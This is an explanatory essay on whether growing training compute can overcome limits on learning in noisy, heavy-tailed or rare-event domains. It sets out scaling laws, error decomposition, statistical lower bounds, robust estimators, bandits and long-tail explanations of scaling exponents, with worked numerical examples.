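# Can more compute overcome the limits on learning in uncertain, heavy-tailed environments?

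## The claim and what compute can change

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing every rule by hand. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Over the past decade, developers have improved these programs mainly by making them larger and training them on more data with more computing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over that time.

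Some forecasters and scientists doubt that growth in compute can keep bringing improvements in domains that are noisy, sparsely recorded or dominated by rare events, such as markets, wars and storms. Others expect it to, because it has done so in one field after another. They disagree partly because they use the same words for different things.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that the model takes as input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4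 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 10²³ operations.

Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. For a language model, it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2.30 if it gave it one tenth, and zero if it gave it a probability of one.

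A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many models in order to estimate the loss of a bigger one. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, used this form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other values come from the fit. E is a floor, and everything above it shrinks as N and D grow, at rates set by the exponents α and β. Halving a term takes four times the resource if its exponent is 0.5, but about a thousand times if its exponent is 0.1. So even if scaling works, whether it is worth the money depends partly on the exponents.

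### Three versions of the claim

"Compute is not the bottleneck" can mean that data, or feedback from the real world, runs short before compute does (the data claim). Data would then be the binding constraint, meaning that, given the supply of other inputs, adding data would improve results most. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to more capable AI are "grounding problems, not compute problems", where grounding is a supply of verified facts about the world, such as a payment that cleared or a shipment that arrived. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument based on how many more examples a model needs than a person does.

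The uncertainty claim is that some things cannot be predicted from the information anyone has, so every learner faces the same limit. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, argues that no mind can recover information that nobody measured or that has since been destroyed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", apply similar reasoning to forecasting elections and other political events.

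According to the tail claim, more compute always helps a little, but heavy tails make the returns so slow that they amount to a limit. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) argues that scaling laws make scientific standards of reliability impractical to reach.

These claims call for different evidence and different remedies. If the data claim is right, a plentiful new source of data solves the problem. If the uncertainty claim is right, more records of the same kind will not help, and someone has to measure something new. The tail claim could be true even with unlimited data and accurate instruments.

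The best-known opposing view comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. His evidence is historical. The program that defeated Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Some twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and simple shapes. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who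 assume a fixed amount of it build in human expertise, which helps at first and then plateaus, while search and learning keep improving as more computation becomes available.

Sutton's essay makes a very strong case against hand-coding but a weaker one against the three claims, because it compares compute with expertise and not with data. A programmer can write down the rules of chess exactly, so a program can play as many practice games as its owner can pay for, and each game ends in a definite result. The speech and vision systems learned from huge training sets. None of these fields lacked examples, and success in them did not depend on foreseeing something like a market crash. The essay gives good reason to expect that compute-intensive methods will forecast wars better than hand-built ones, but it does not show that they will forecast wars well.

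Genewein and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to scaling, add that just giving more compute to brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. They attribute the breakthroughs to more efficient search. Ding and Wang see no conflict between their argument and Sutton's bitter lesson, because the lesson is about algorithms and their argument is about the environments in which algorithms learn.

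### Heavy-tailed outcomes and rare cases

A quantity is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are common enough to dominate totals and averages. Height is not heavy-tailed. It roughly follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, and if people average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest 1% account for about 1.1% of total height.

In a Pareto distribution, by contrast, the probability that a value exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest possible value and a is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. When a is above 1, the top fraction P of cases holds a share P^((a−1)/a) of the total. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives this formula in terms of an exponent equal to a + 1.

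| Distribution | Share of the total held by the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 4% of the mean (height) | 1.1% |
| Normal, standard deviation one third of the mean | 1.9% |
| Pareto, tail index 3 | 4.6% |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | 10% |
| Pareto, tail index 1.5 | 22% |
| Pareto, tail index 1.16 | 53% |

*Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) shows that a tail index of about 1.16 produces the "80/20 rule", in which a fifth of the population holds four fifths of the resource. Newman fitted exponents that correspond to a tail index of 1.3 for the populations of US cities, about 1.1 for the fortunes of the richest Americans, and 0.8 for the intensity of wars from 1816 to 1980, measured as battle deaths relative to population. When the index is below 1, as in the fit for wars, the theoretical average is infinite, so the average intensity of the wars on record is a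 poor guide to the average for another set of wars.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because the dataset contains only 119 wars. Newman also points out that many lopsided quantities do not follow a power law. The abundance of North American bird species probably follows a log-normal distribution, which has a lighter tail, and the sizes of forest fires may follow a power law only up to a cutoff.

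Heavy-tailed outcomes are different from a long tail of rare cases, which consists of very many kinds of situation, each rare, that together make up much of what a system encounters. Unusual words and odd objects on a road are examples. People often confuse the two patterns because both often follow power laws, but the power law describes how large events are in the first and how often each kind of situation occurs in the second. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) traces scaling laws to the ever rarer features in natural data.

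An insurer might understand every type of claim it receives and still have little idea of next year's total, because one hurricane could cost more than everything else combined. A self-driving car has the opposite problem when it encounters a mattress, a runaway horse or a traffic light on the back of a lorry. None of these is extreme, but there are a great many such situations, and the car may have seen none of them before. The two problems can also occur together, when a situation is both new and catastrophic.

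Econlib, an economics website, describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which an AI system's knowledge is a set of points scattered over a landscape, with gaps between them. Scale adds points, which shrinks the gaps and raises average quality. A random question is still more likely to fall into a wide gap than a narrow one because wide gaps take up more room, so users encounter more error than the average gap would suggest. This is theory, not measurement, but it shows how average performance can improve steadily while users continue to run into unpleasant surprises.

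### Where error comes from

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divided a learner's avoidable error into three parts. Adding the unavoidable part gives four:

- Irreducible error is what remains even for the best possible predictor given the available inputs. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, use the standard name for this floor, the Bayes risk.
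- Approximation error is the gap between that predictor and the best one that the chosen family of models can express.
- Estimation error is the further gap that opens because the learner fits a finite sample instead of the whole population.
- Optimisation error is what the learner loses by stopping before it has found the best fit to the sample.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a program has to give a probability of heads for the next flip. The best forecast is 0.7, and its average loss of 0.611 is irreducible. Now suppose the program sees ten flips, six of them heads. The forecast that best fits this sample is 0.6, which raises the average loss to 0.632. The increase is estimation error. If training starts at 0.5 and stops at 0.55 to save time, the loss rises further to 0.658, and this second increase is optimisation error. There is no approximation error, because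 the program could have forecast 0.7. If it could only forecast 0.5, its loss would stay at 0.693 however many flips it saw.

| Part of the error | Effect of more compute | What else shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Shrinks it directly | A better training algorithm |
| Approximation | Shrinks it by paying for a larger model | A model better suited to the problem |
| Estimation | None directly, if the data are fixed | More data or better assumptions |
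| Irreducible | None | New measurements |

In the coin example, compute moves the forecast from 0.55 to 0.6, and further compute doesn't change it. More flips would reduce the estimation error, which averages roughly 1/(2n) for n flips, or about 0.05 after ten and 0.0005 after a thousand. A better assumption can also reduce the error, without more flips. If the mint makes only coins with a 70% or a 30% chance of heads, and the program uses that fact, six heads in ten flips favor the 70% coin, and the estimation error disappears.

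The floor depends on the program's inputs. Suppose there are two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that is fair, and somebody picks between them at random before each flip. A program that cannot tell them apart faces the same floor as before, 0.611. If it has a camera that identifies the coin, the floor drops to 0.509. "Irreducible" always means irreducible from the given inputs. People can easily forget this when they call an election or a storm unpredictable.

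Bottou and Bousquet used their split to separate two kinds of learning problem. A problem is small-scale if the examples run out before the computing time does, in which case the learner may as well fit its sample thoroughly. It is large-scale if computing time runs out first, and then a rough fit to more examples can beat a careful fit to fewer. The terms don't refer to absolute size, so a training run on trillions of tokens is small-scale if no more text is available and computing power is left over, which is roughly what the data claim predicts for frontier AI.

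We can't tell from scaling curves whether this has happened. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text (the part no one could predict) and the parameter term as approximation error, but their data term combines estimation error with the effect of passing over the data only once. By the factor-of-six rule, developers who add fresh tokens also add compute, so it is hard to know whether the extra data or the extra compute lowered the loss.

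*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a loss formula with a term that rises with model size and falls with the amount of data. Under this formula, enlarging a model on a fixed dataset eventually makes it worse, and loss approaches its floor only if the data also grow fast enough. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) considers the reverse case, in which model capacity and data are unlimited but compute can still be the limit, because avoidable loss remains until training converges on the rarest patterns.

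Compute can also reduce estimation error indirectly, by producing data. Genewein and colleagues list simulation, self-play and using extra computation to filter a model's own output, and conclude that a shortage of data may be "a friction but not a fundamental blocker". Ding and Wang reply that text a model generates for itself loses its connection to reality. Each side seems to be right about different problems. Simulating the coin requires already knowing that it lands heads 70% of the time, and a simulator with the wrong bias will produce a million flips of wrong data. Chess programs avoid this problem because the rules fully describe the game. For a pandemic or a financial panic, the simulator is a guess fitted to scarce data, although a good one can still teach a model a lot about the parts of the problem that scientists understand.

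More compute cannot get around irreducible error. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling as the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. For the two coins with the camera in place, that fraction is about 17%. The proof that no model can exceed the ceiling uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing an input cannot add information about the answer. Majumdar splits the shortfall from 100% into a part that more context would remove, as when a medical diagnosis lacks a test result, and a part that nothing can remove because the right answer is a matter of taste. The uncertainty claim applies to questions whose answers depend on facts missing from the input, but not to mathematics, because formal proofs and arithmetic have no shortfall.

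Errors that persist as compute grows may still be reducible. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) tracked 3,166 questions about images across five series of models and found that 34.1% of the 15,830 question-and-series pairs stayed in a low-accuracy group even at the highest compute observed. The questions were multiple-choice with a marked correct option, so the errors could come from gaps in the training data or from weaknesses these models share, and a different model might remove them.

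### Limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues list six constraints that would still apply to an artificial superintelligence, a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything.

| Limit | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, the minimum energy for erasing information, the maximum speed of computation, and the most information a finite space can hold |
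| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough, on weather, organisms, economies or societies, run at the world's own pace |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are out of reach with finite space and energy, and building anything takes time and resources |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement restrict prediction and control |
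| Complexity theory | Some problems may need impractical amounts of computation on any machine |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem put some questions beyond any procedure |

Complexity limits are often worst-case bounds, and approximate solutions often perform well with far less compute than the worst case would demand. For example, a delivery firm may have no practical way to find the best route through a thousand stops in every possible town, but it can still plan good routes. Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from the six limits whether a particular feat is possible, such as curing ageing or restoring the pre-industrial climate.

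The same caveat weakens some broader impossibility results. Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use computability theory, among other tools, to argue that language models will keep hallucinating (stating falsehoods confidently) no matter how large they become. Majumdar objects that such proofs show that failure must occur, but not how much of it to expect on a given task. A model that erred once in a trillion questions would satisfy such a theorem, but its errors would not matter in practice. *The Structure of Opacity* concedes that its own theorems leave open the possibility that every problem people care about is tractable. Its case therefore rests on the observation that people looking for shortcuts in chess and medicine have often failed to find them. This is evidence, but a better searcher could overturn it by finding shortcuts that people missed.

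Methods that exploit typical cases can't make up for information a forecaster lacks. The 0.611 in the coin example is already an average for the best possible forecaster, so no such method can achieve a lower one. The reply that worst cases seldom arise therefore works well against arguments from complexity and logic, but not against the uncertainty claim. Assessing that claim requires estimating how high the floor is for hurricanes or elections, how far current systems are above it, and what it would cost to measure the things that would lower it.

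## Mathematical limits on learning from heavy-tailed outcomes

The tail claim can be tested mathematically on one narrow task, estimating an average from a sample. Mathematicians have worked out how slowly the error falls as the sample grows. Their main tool is the lower bound, a theorem that no method can get the error below a stated level with a given amount of data, however much compute it uses.

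### Two worlds, one sample

To prove a lower bound, a mathematician constructs two hypothetical worlds that often produce identical data but have different correct answers. For example, suppose a trader holds one of two contracts and doesn't know which. Both pay nothing on 99.9% of days. On the other days, contract A pays $1,000 and contract B loses $1,000, so A earns $1 a day on average and B loses $1 a day.

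After 1,000 days there is a 37% chance that nothing has happened, whichever contract the trader holds. A forecasting program then has to turn a list of 1,000 zeros into one number. A number that is zero or more is at least $1 too high for contract B, and one that is zero or less is at least $1 too low for contract A. So for at least one of the contracts, the program will be wrong by $1 or more at least 37% of the time. Picking the answer at random can at best halve that risk. A faster computer doesn't help, because the program gets the same 1,000 zeros under either contract.

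*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) uses a pair like this to prove that no estimator can guarantee an error much below σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of independent draws. In the example, σ is about $32 and √n is about 32, which gives the $1. With 4,000 days of records, an event has to be rarer to go unseen. If it happens once in 4,000 days and σ is still $32, the payoff is $2,000 and the average is 50 cents, so four times the data halves the unavoidable error.

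### How fast the error can fall

Fixing the standard deviation limits how large the hidden payoff can be. Many heavy-tailed quantities have no finite standard deviation, so they need a weaker limit, such as one on the moment of order 1+e. This moment is the average of the distance from the mean raised to the power 1+e. When e is 1, it is the variance. When e is less than 1, large deviations count for less, so the moment can be finite even if the variance is not.

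In the contracts, let the rare event have probability 1/n and payoff c. The moment of order 1+e is then about c^(1+e)/n. If we fix that moment at 1, the payoff is n^(1/(1+e)), and the average, c/n, is n^(−e/(1+e)). The averages in the two worlds differ by this amount, so no estimator's guaranteed error can shrink faster. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) gives the full proof. *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) reaches the same rate by another technique and corrects a small mistake in the constants.

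| Moments finite up to order | Error falls as | Data needed for ten times the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (finite variance, e = 1) | n^(−0.5) | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 (e = 0.5) | n^(−0.33) | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 (e = 0.25) | n^(−0.2) | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 (e = 0.1) | n^(−0.09) | about 10¹¹ times |

A Pareto distribution has finite moments only of orders below its tail index, so the index determines which row of the table applies. Newman's fit for US cities has an index of 1.3, which implies that ten times the accuracy takes about 20,000 times the data. The fit for the largest American fortunes has an index of about 1.1, which corresponds to the bottom row and requires more data than a survey of all eight billion or so people alive could provide. The intensity of wars has an index below 1, so it has no finite average.

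### What robust estimators repair

The sample average is a poor estimator of the mean when tails are heavy, though some of its error is avoidable. If the variance is finite, the error is usually around σ/√n, but a single extreme observation can make it much larger. Someone who knows only the variance and wants to be 99.9999% sure has to allow for an error of up to 1,000 × σ/√n.

The median of means does much better. It splits the data into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages, so an extreme observation distorts only one group's average. For the same confidence, a statistician would use 111 groups, and the allowance would fall to about 21 × σ/√n. An estimator by Olivier Catoni lowers it to about 5 × σ/√n. The ordinary average is the value around which deviations sum to zero. Catoni replaces each deviation with a function of it that grows only logarithmically,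 so a deviation a thousand times as large might count only fourteen times as much. Trimmed means, which drop or pull in the most extreme observations, have a similar guarantee.

This protection can make the estimate too low, as a small example shows. Suppose an insurer receives nine claims, in thousands of dollars: 2, 3, 1, 4, 2, 300, 3, 2, 1. The average is 35. The averages of successive groups of three are 2, 102 and 2, so the median of means is 2. If claims of 300 occur once in ten thousand, 2 is an excellent estimate of the long-run average and 35 is far too high. But nine claims are too few to rule out a rate of one in nine, in which case 35 is about right and the median of means is far too low because it almost ignores the largest claim.

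More data limits the ambiguity to rarer events but doesn't eliminate it. Robust estimators improve the confidence but not the exponent of the error rate. For infinite variance, Lugosi and Mendelson report that the median of means achieves an error of order n^(−e/(1+e)). This matches the lower bound, so no estimator can have a better exponent for every such distribution. They also prove that if the statistician knows only that the variance is finite, no single estimator can give the best guarantee at very different confidence levels. Devroye and colleagues show that knowing the variance to within a constant factor is enough to construct one that does.

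None of this takes much computing, since a median of means needs hardly more than an average. Compute matters more when the same ideas are applied to machine learning. In *Better scalability under potentially heavy-tailed feedback*, Holland (2020) considers learners whose losses or gradients (the signals a program uses to adjust its parameters) may be heavy-tailed. Earlier methods took a robust average of the gradients at every training step, which requires a lot of computation when there are many parameters. Holland instead trains several candidates on separate parts of the data, using little computation, and then applies a robust rule to choose among them or combine them. This gets a learner close to the statistical limit with less computation than the earlier methods. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, it makes optimisation more efficient but does not lower the floor on estimation error.

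### Small samples

The exponents describe what happens as samples grow, but a researcher with 30 or 300 observations needs to know how reliable that sample is. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposed a measure called kappa for this purpose. It measures how fast the typical error of a sum grows as draws are added, with the error of n draws growing as n^(1/(2−kappa)). For a normal distribution, kappa is 0 and the error grows as √n. When kappa is 1, the error grows as fast as n, so averaging more draws doesn't help.

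Kappa can distinguish between distributions that have the same tail index. A Pareto distribution with an index of 3 and Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (a symmetric bell shape with heavy tails) have the same tail index, and both have finite variance. But for a sum of two draws, kappa is 0.47 for the Pareto and 0.29 for Student's t. Kappa falls slowly as the sum grows, and is still 0.28 for the Pareto at a hundred draws. Taleb regards anything above 0.15 as a warning against confidence intervals that assume a normal distribution, and this warning would apply to a lot of published work on markets.

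Taleb also calculates how many draws match the reliability of 30 normal ones: 120 for Student's t, 543 for the Pareto with an index of 3, and more than a billion extra for the 80/20 Pareto. These numbers are too high because they come from a shortcut formula that doesn't follow from the definition of kappa. Using the definition, 75 draws are always enough for Student's t and 114 for the Pareto with an index of 3, while the 80/20 Pareto needs about 1.6 million. Heavy tails can still require enormous samples, but many researchers could collect enough data for the two milder cases.

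### Choosing where to look

A learner that can choose what to observe might do better than one that passively receives a sample. The standard model of such a learner is the multi-armed bandit. On each round, the learner picks one of several options and sees a random reward. Its regret is how much less reward it collects than it would by always picking the option with the highest average reward.

*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) modifies a common strategy that adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's estimated average and picks the option with the highest total. It replaces the ordinary average with a robust one. With finite variance, regret then grows in proportion to (log n)/Δ, where n is now the number of rounds and Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best. This is the same order as for rewards with hard upper and lower limits, so moderately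 heavy tails barely affect how regret grows.

If the variance is infinite but the moment of order 1+e is finite, Δ in the formula becomes Δ^(1/e). For a gap of 0.1, in units where that moment is at most 1, the multiplier on log n rises from 10 when e is 1 to 100 when e is 0.5, and to ten billion when e is 0.1. Bubeck and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. In their analysis of the worst gap for a given number of rounds n, regret grows as n^(1/(1+e)), ignoring constants and a logarithm. Over a million rounds, that is about 1,000 units if e is 1 and about 285,000 if e is 0.1. Regret per round falls as n^(−e/(1+e)), the same exponent as for a passive sample. Choosing which option to try can avoid many wasted trials, but in the worst case it does not improve this exponent.

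### Heavy tails in the inputs

So far, the outcomes have been heavy-tailed. The inputs that a program uses to make predictions can be heavy-tailed too, and the results are then less uniformly bad. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-Wise I.I.D. Heavy-Tailed Data* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, October 2026) studies linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs and training estimates the weights. Each input varies independently with a tail index a below 2, so its variance is infinite, but the noise in the outcomes is light-tailed. The key quantity is the sample ratio r, the number of training examples per input.

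| | Normal inputs | Heavy-tailed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) error | Falls as r^(−1/2) | Falls as r^(−1/a), which is faster |
| Chance of an error above a fixed size | Falls exponentially in r | Falls as 1/r |

If the inputs have a tail index of 1.5, ten times as many examples shrink the typical error by a factor of 4.6, compared with 3.2 for normally distributed inputs. But a 1% chance of a large error falls only to about 0.1%, whereas with normal inputs it would fall to something like 10⁻²⁰.

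Both effects have the same cause. An extreme input in the training data makes the effect of its weight stand out from the noise, so the program learns that weight very accurately. But a new case may have its extreme value in a different input, where even a slight error in the weight causes a large error in the prediction. In this model the mean squared error is infinite at every sample ratio, while the median error falls quickly. A benchmark that reports typical performance would therefore show rapid progress even though the system's worst mistakes were becoming rarer only slowly.

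A better learning algorithm would not change the pattern. Takanami and colleagues also calculated the error of the best possible predictor, which knows the true distributions of the weights and the noise, and found that it scales in the same way. No neural network trained on the same data could beat this predictor on average. The calculation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, but simulations with between 128 and 4,096 inputs closely matched the results. The model's assumption that the true relationship is linear is a more serious limitation. Real systems might respond differently to extreme inputs, for instance by levelling off, which would limit the errors.

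### Competence at long tasks

The results above concern estimates and single predictions, but many hopes for AI rest on agents that pursue goals over many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at enough long tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Anything that makes it harder to learn how the environment works would therefore also make it harder to become good at such tasks.

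Their environment has a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully. The probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for each goal, its chance of success is at least 1−δ times that of the best possible agent. From its choices alone, an observer can then work out the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most:

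√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

In the proof, an observer gives the agent a choice between two goals, such as making a transition happen at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the more likely one. The observer varies the threshold until the agent's choice flips, which reveals roughly how probable the transition is, so the agent's behaviour must already contain that information.

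The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

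Richens and colleagues conclude that agents can generalise over long horizons only where learning the dynamics is feasible, and that some learning will have to happen in the environment itself, at the environment's speed. This gives some support to the data claim but less to the tail claim, because the bound is loose for rare events. For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for a transition with probability 0.5 must be correct to within about 0.07. For a transition with probability 0.001, the permitted error is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so an agent could satisfy the definition of competence without a useful estimate of how likely a one-in-a-thousand disaster is. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of that probability would require goals of over 200,000 steps.

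The theorem also doesn't specify where the agent's knowledge comes from, which could be textbooks or a good simulator instead of long experience. Competence here means performing nearly as well as the best possible agent, which itself often fails in an environment that nobody can predict well.

### From theorem to forecast

Anyone using these bounds to make a forecast about AI would have to show that the task depends on an average, that nobody knows the shape of the distribution in advance, and that no other evidence is available. Few real tasks meet all three conditions.

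A lower bound of this kind describes the hardest case in a class. For example, Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) prove in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* that a yes-or-no classification problem can require 2¹⁰⁰ samples for an error of 1%, even when its inputs carry only 2 bits of entropy, the uncertainty of two coin flips. But a learner can need that many only if knowing the right answer for one input doesn't help predict the answers for others, so that the learner has to learn every unseen rare fact separately. If the answers follow a rule, a program that finds the rule needs far fewer samples.

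A heavy tail alone doesn't imply slow learning either. *Fast learning rates with heavy-tailed losses* (Dinh, Ho and colleagues, 2016) proves that avoidable error can fall almost as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so cutting it tenfold takes little more than ten times the data. The losses must have many finite moments, and models that score almost as well as the best one must also have similar losses to it on individual cases. The paper shows that these conditions can hold for a standard clustering method. The result doesn't cover the infinite-variance rows of the table.

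Prior knowledge can change even the infinite-variance rows. Suppose a statistician knows that fortunes follow a Pareto distribution exactly, with a minimum of 1 and an index somewhere near 1.1. She can then use the whole sample, including the many small fortunes, to estimate the index, and calculate the average from it. Ten times the accuracy now takes 100 times the data instead of 10¹¹ times. But this gain depends almost entirely on the assumption that the distribution is exactly Pareto. If the index is 1.1, the average is 11, but if no fortune can exceed 100,000, the average is about 7.5. Even without that ceiling, a sample of 10,000 would contain a fortune above 100,000 only about 3% of the time, so the statistician could hardly tell from the data whether the ceiling exists.

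*Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, November 2026) works out what a bandit learner needs to know. It calls a reward distribution visible if what a rare event adds to the average is at most a fixed multiple of the statistical noise in the rewards seen without it. Pareto rewards pass one version of this test as long as the tail index is bounded away from 1, because fairly large rewards arrive early and are evidence of larger ones. The trader's contract A fails because the other rewards give no evidence of the $1,000.

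Regret grows only logarithmically if the best option is visible and the learner knows the multiple, even if the learner doesn't know which moments are finite. When the best option isn't visible, a strategy with a fixed exploration budget can suffer regret that grows as a power of the number of rounds. Do and Nguyen also prove that no strategy can keep regret logarithmic for all visible distributions without knowing the multiple, so the necessary assumption has to come from outside the sample.

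The most promising way for compute to help is probably by training a large model on many other subjects, which may give it good assumptions to apply to a small dataset. Similarly, an engineer who has never seen a particular bridge fail can still say something useful about how it might. The bounds don't rule this out, but they also don't show how good the assumptions will be.

New measurements can be even more efficient. The trader could read the contract instead of waiting thousands of days for outcomes that distinguish contract A from contract B. An insurer with few records of hurricane losses can inspect roofs and sea walls. The theorem no longer applies once such evidence is included, because the sample no longer looks the same in both possible worlds.

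A decision-maker can also limit its exposure to the tail. Suppose an insurer's claims follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an index of 1.1, and so average 11. If the insurer caps each payout at 100, its average payout falls to about 4.7, and 10,000 claims are enough to estimate that average to within about 2%. The other 6.3 per claim falls on the policyholders or a reinsurer, who then face the harder estimation problem. A government that has to deal with the whole disaster may be unable to transfer the excess losses to anyone else.

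Asking a different question can have the same effect. Devroye and colleagues point out that for yes-or-no outcomes, the ordinary average of n observations has an error of order 1/√n at any chosen confidence level. Whether a war will start next year is a yes-or-no outcome, even though the number of deaths is heavy-tailed. An AI system could therefore become good at forecasting whether wars start but remain poor at forecasting how many people they kill.

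The theorems can also be too optimistic, because the results on averages assume independent draws from a distribution that never changes. Financial crashes come in clusters, so a century of daily returns contains far fewer independent examples than days, and the early decades may describe an economy that no longer exists. A forecaster should then expect worse rates than those in the table.

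## How a long tail of rare cases produces scaling laws

Learning can be slow even when no outcome is extreme, because there may be very many things to learn. Most words, facts and traffic situations are rare, so each new batch of data mostly repeats the common ones. A scaling law follows from this in a few lines of algebra.

### The basic derivation

Suppose that each example contains one pattern, that a learner needs to see a pattern only once, and that knowing one pattern doesn't help with any other. Rank the patterns from the most common to the rarest, and let the frequency of the k-th be proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive number. The smaller a is, the longer the tail. The error after n examples follows in four steps:

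1. Ignoring constants, pattern k should have appeared about n/k^(1+a) times.
2. That number is about one when k is n^(1/(1+a)). The learner has met most of the patterns that are more common than this one but only a small share of the rarer ones.
3. The patterns beyond rank K make up a share of all examples that shrinks as K^−a.
4. Replacing K with n^(1/(1+a)) gives an unseen share that falls as n^(−a/(1+a)).

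The learner fails only on patterns it has never seen, so its error rate equals the unseen share. The exponent has the same form as in the worst-case rate for heavy-tailed averages, because in both cases most of the error comes from events with a probability of about 1/n.

Hutter (2021) derived this law and its constants in *Learning Curve Theory*. The table applies his formula to a case where the patterns from rank K onwards make up exactly K^−a of all examples. The most common pattern then accounts for half of all examples when a = 1 and about 7% when a = 0.1.

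| Examples seen | Different patterns met (a = 1) | Unseen share (a = 1) | Different patterns met (a = 0.1) | Unseen share (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 8.9% | 84 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 180 | 0.89% | 5,600 | 51% |
| 1 million | 1,800 | 0.089% | 370,000 | 34% |
| 1 trillion | 1.8 million | 0.00009% | 105 billion | 9.5% |

A hundred times as much data cuts the error tenfold if a is 1, but only by about a third if a is 0.1. With a at 0.1, a learner that has seen a trillion examples, containing about 105 billion different patterns, still finds a new pattern in almost one example out of ten.

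### From lookup tables to skills

Hutter wanted to explain why measured scaling exponents are so small. The error of a model with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data typically falls as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1), but researchers had measured exponents well below 1/2. Hutter conjectured that any explanation would have to assume data of unlimited complexity.

His learner is a lookup table. It stores each pattern with the right answer and fails on anything new. If there are m equally common patterns, its error after n examples falls exponentially, as e^(−n/m). If the patterns' frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n. The small exponents appear when the frequencies follow a power law.

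Hutter also applied the model to the first 20,469 words of a book. More than half of the different words appeared only once, and a power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well. But at larger sample sizes the error fell faster than the fitted law, because the sample has a finite vocabulary and so its tail of rare words eventually ends.

A lookup table can't generalise, and Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea closer to neural networks. It replaces patterns with quanta, which are indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, such as continuing a numbered list. One quantum can cover a huge number of examples, including new ones. A network may need many examples to learn each quantum, but this changes only the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent.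 If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, and its avoidable error falls as N^−a.

The model also shows how average error can fall smoothly even when individual tasks are learned suddenly. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each one, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. The networks went from failing a puzzle to solving it quite abruptly, usually starting with the common ones, while the average error over all the puzzles fell smoothly.

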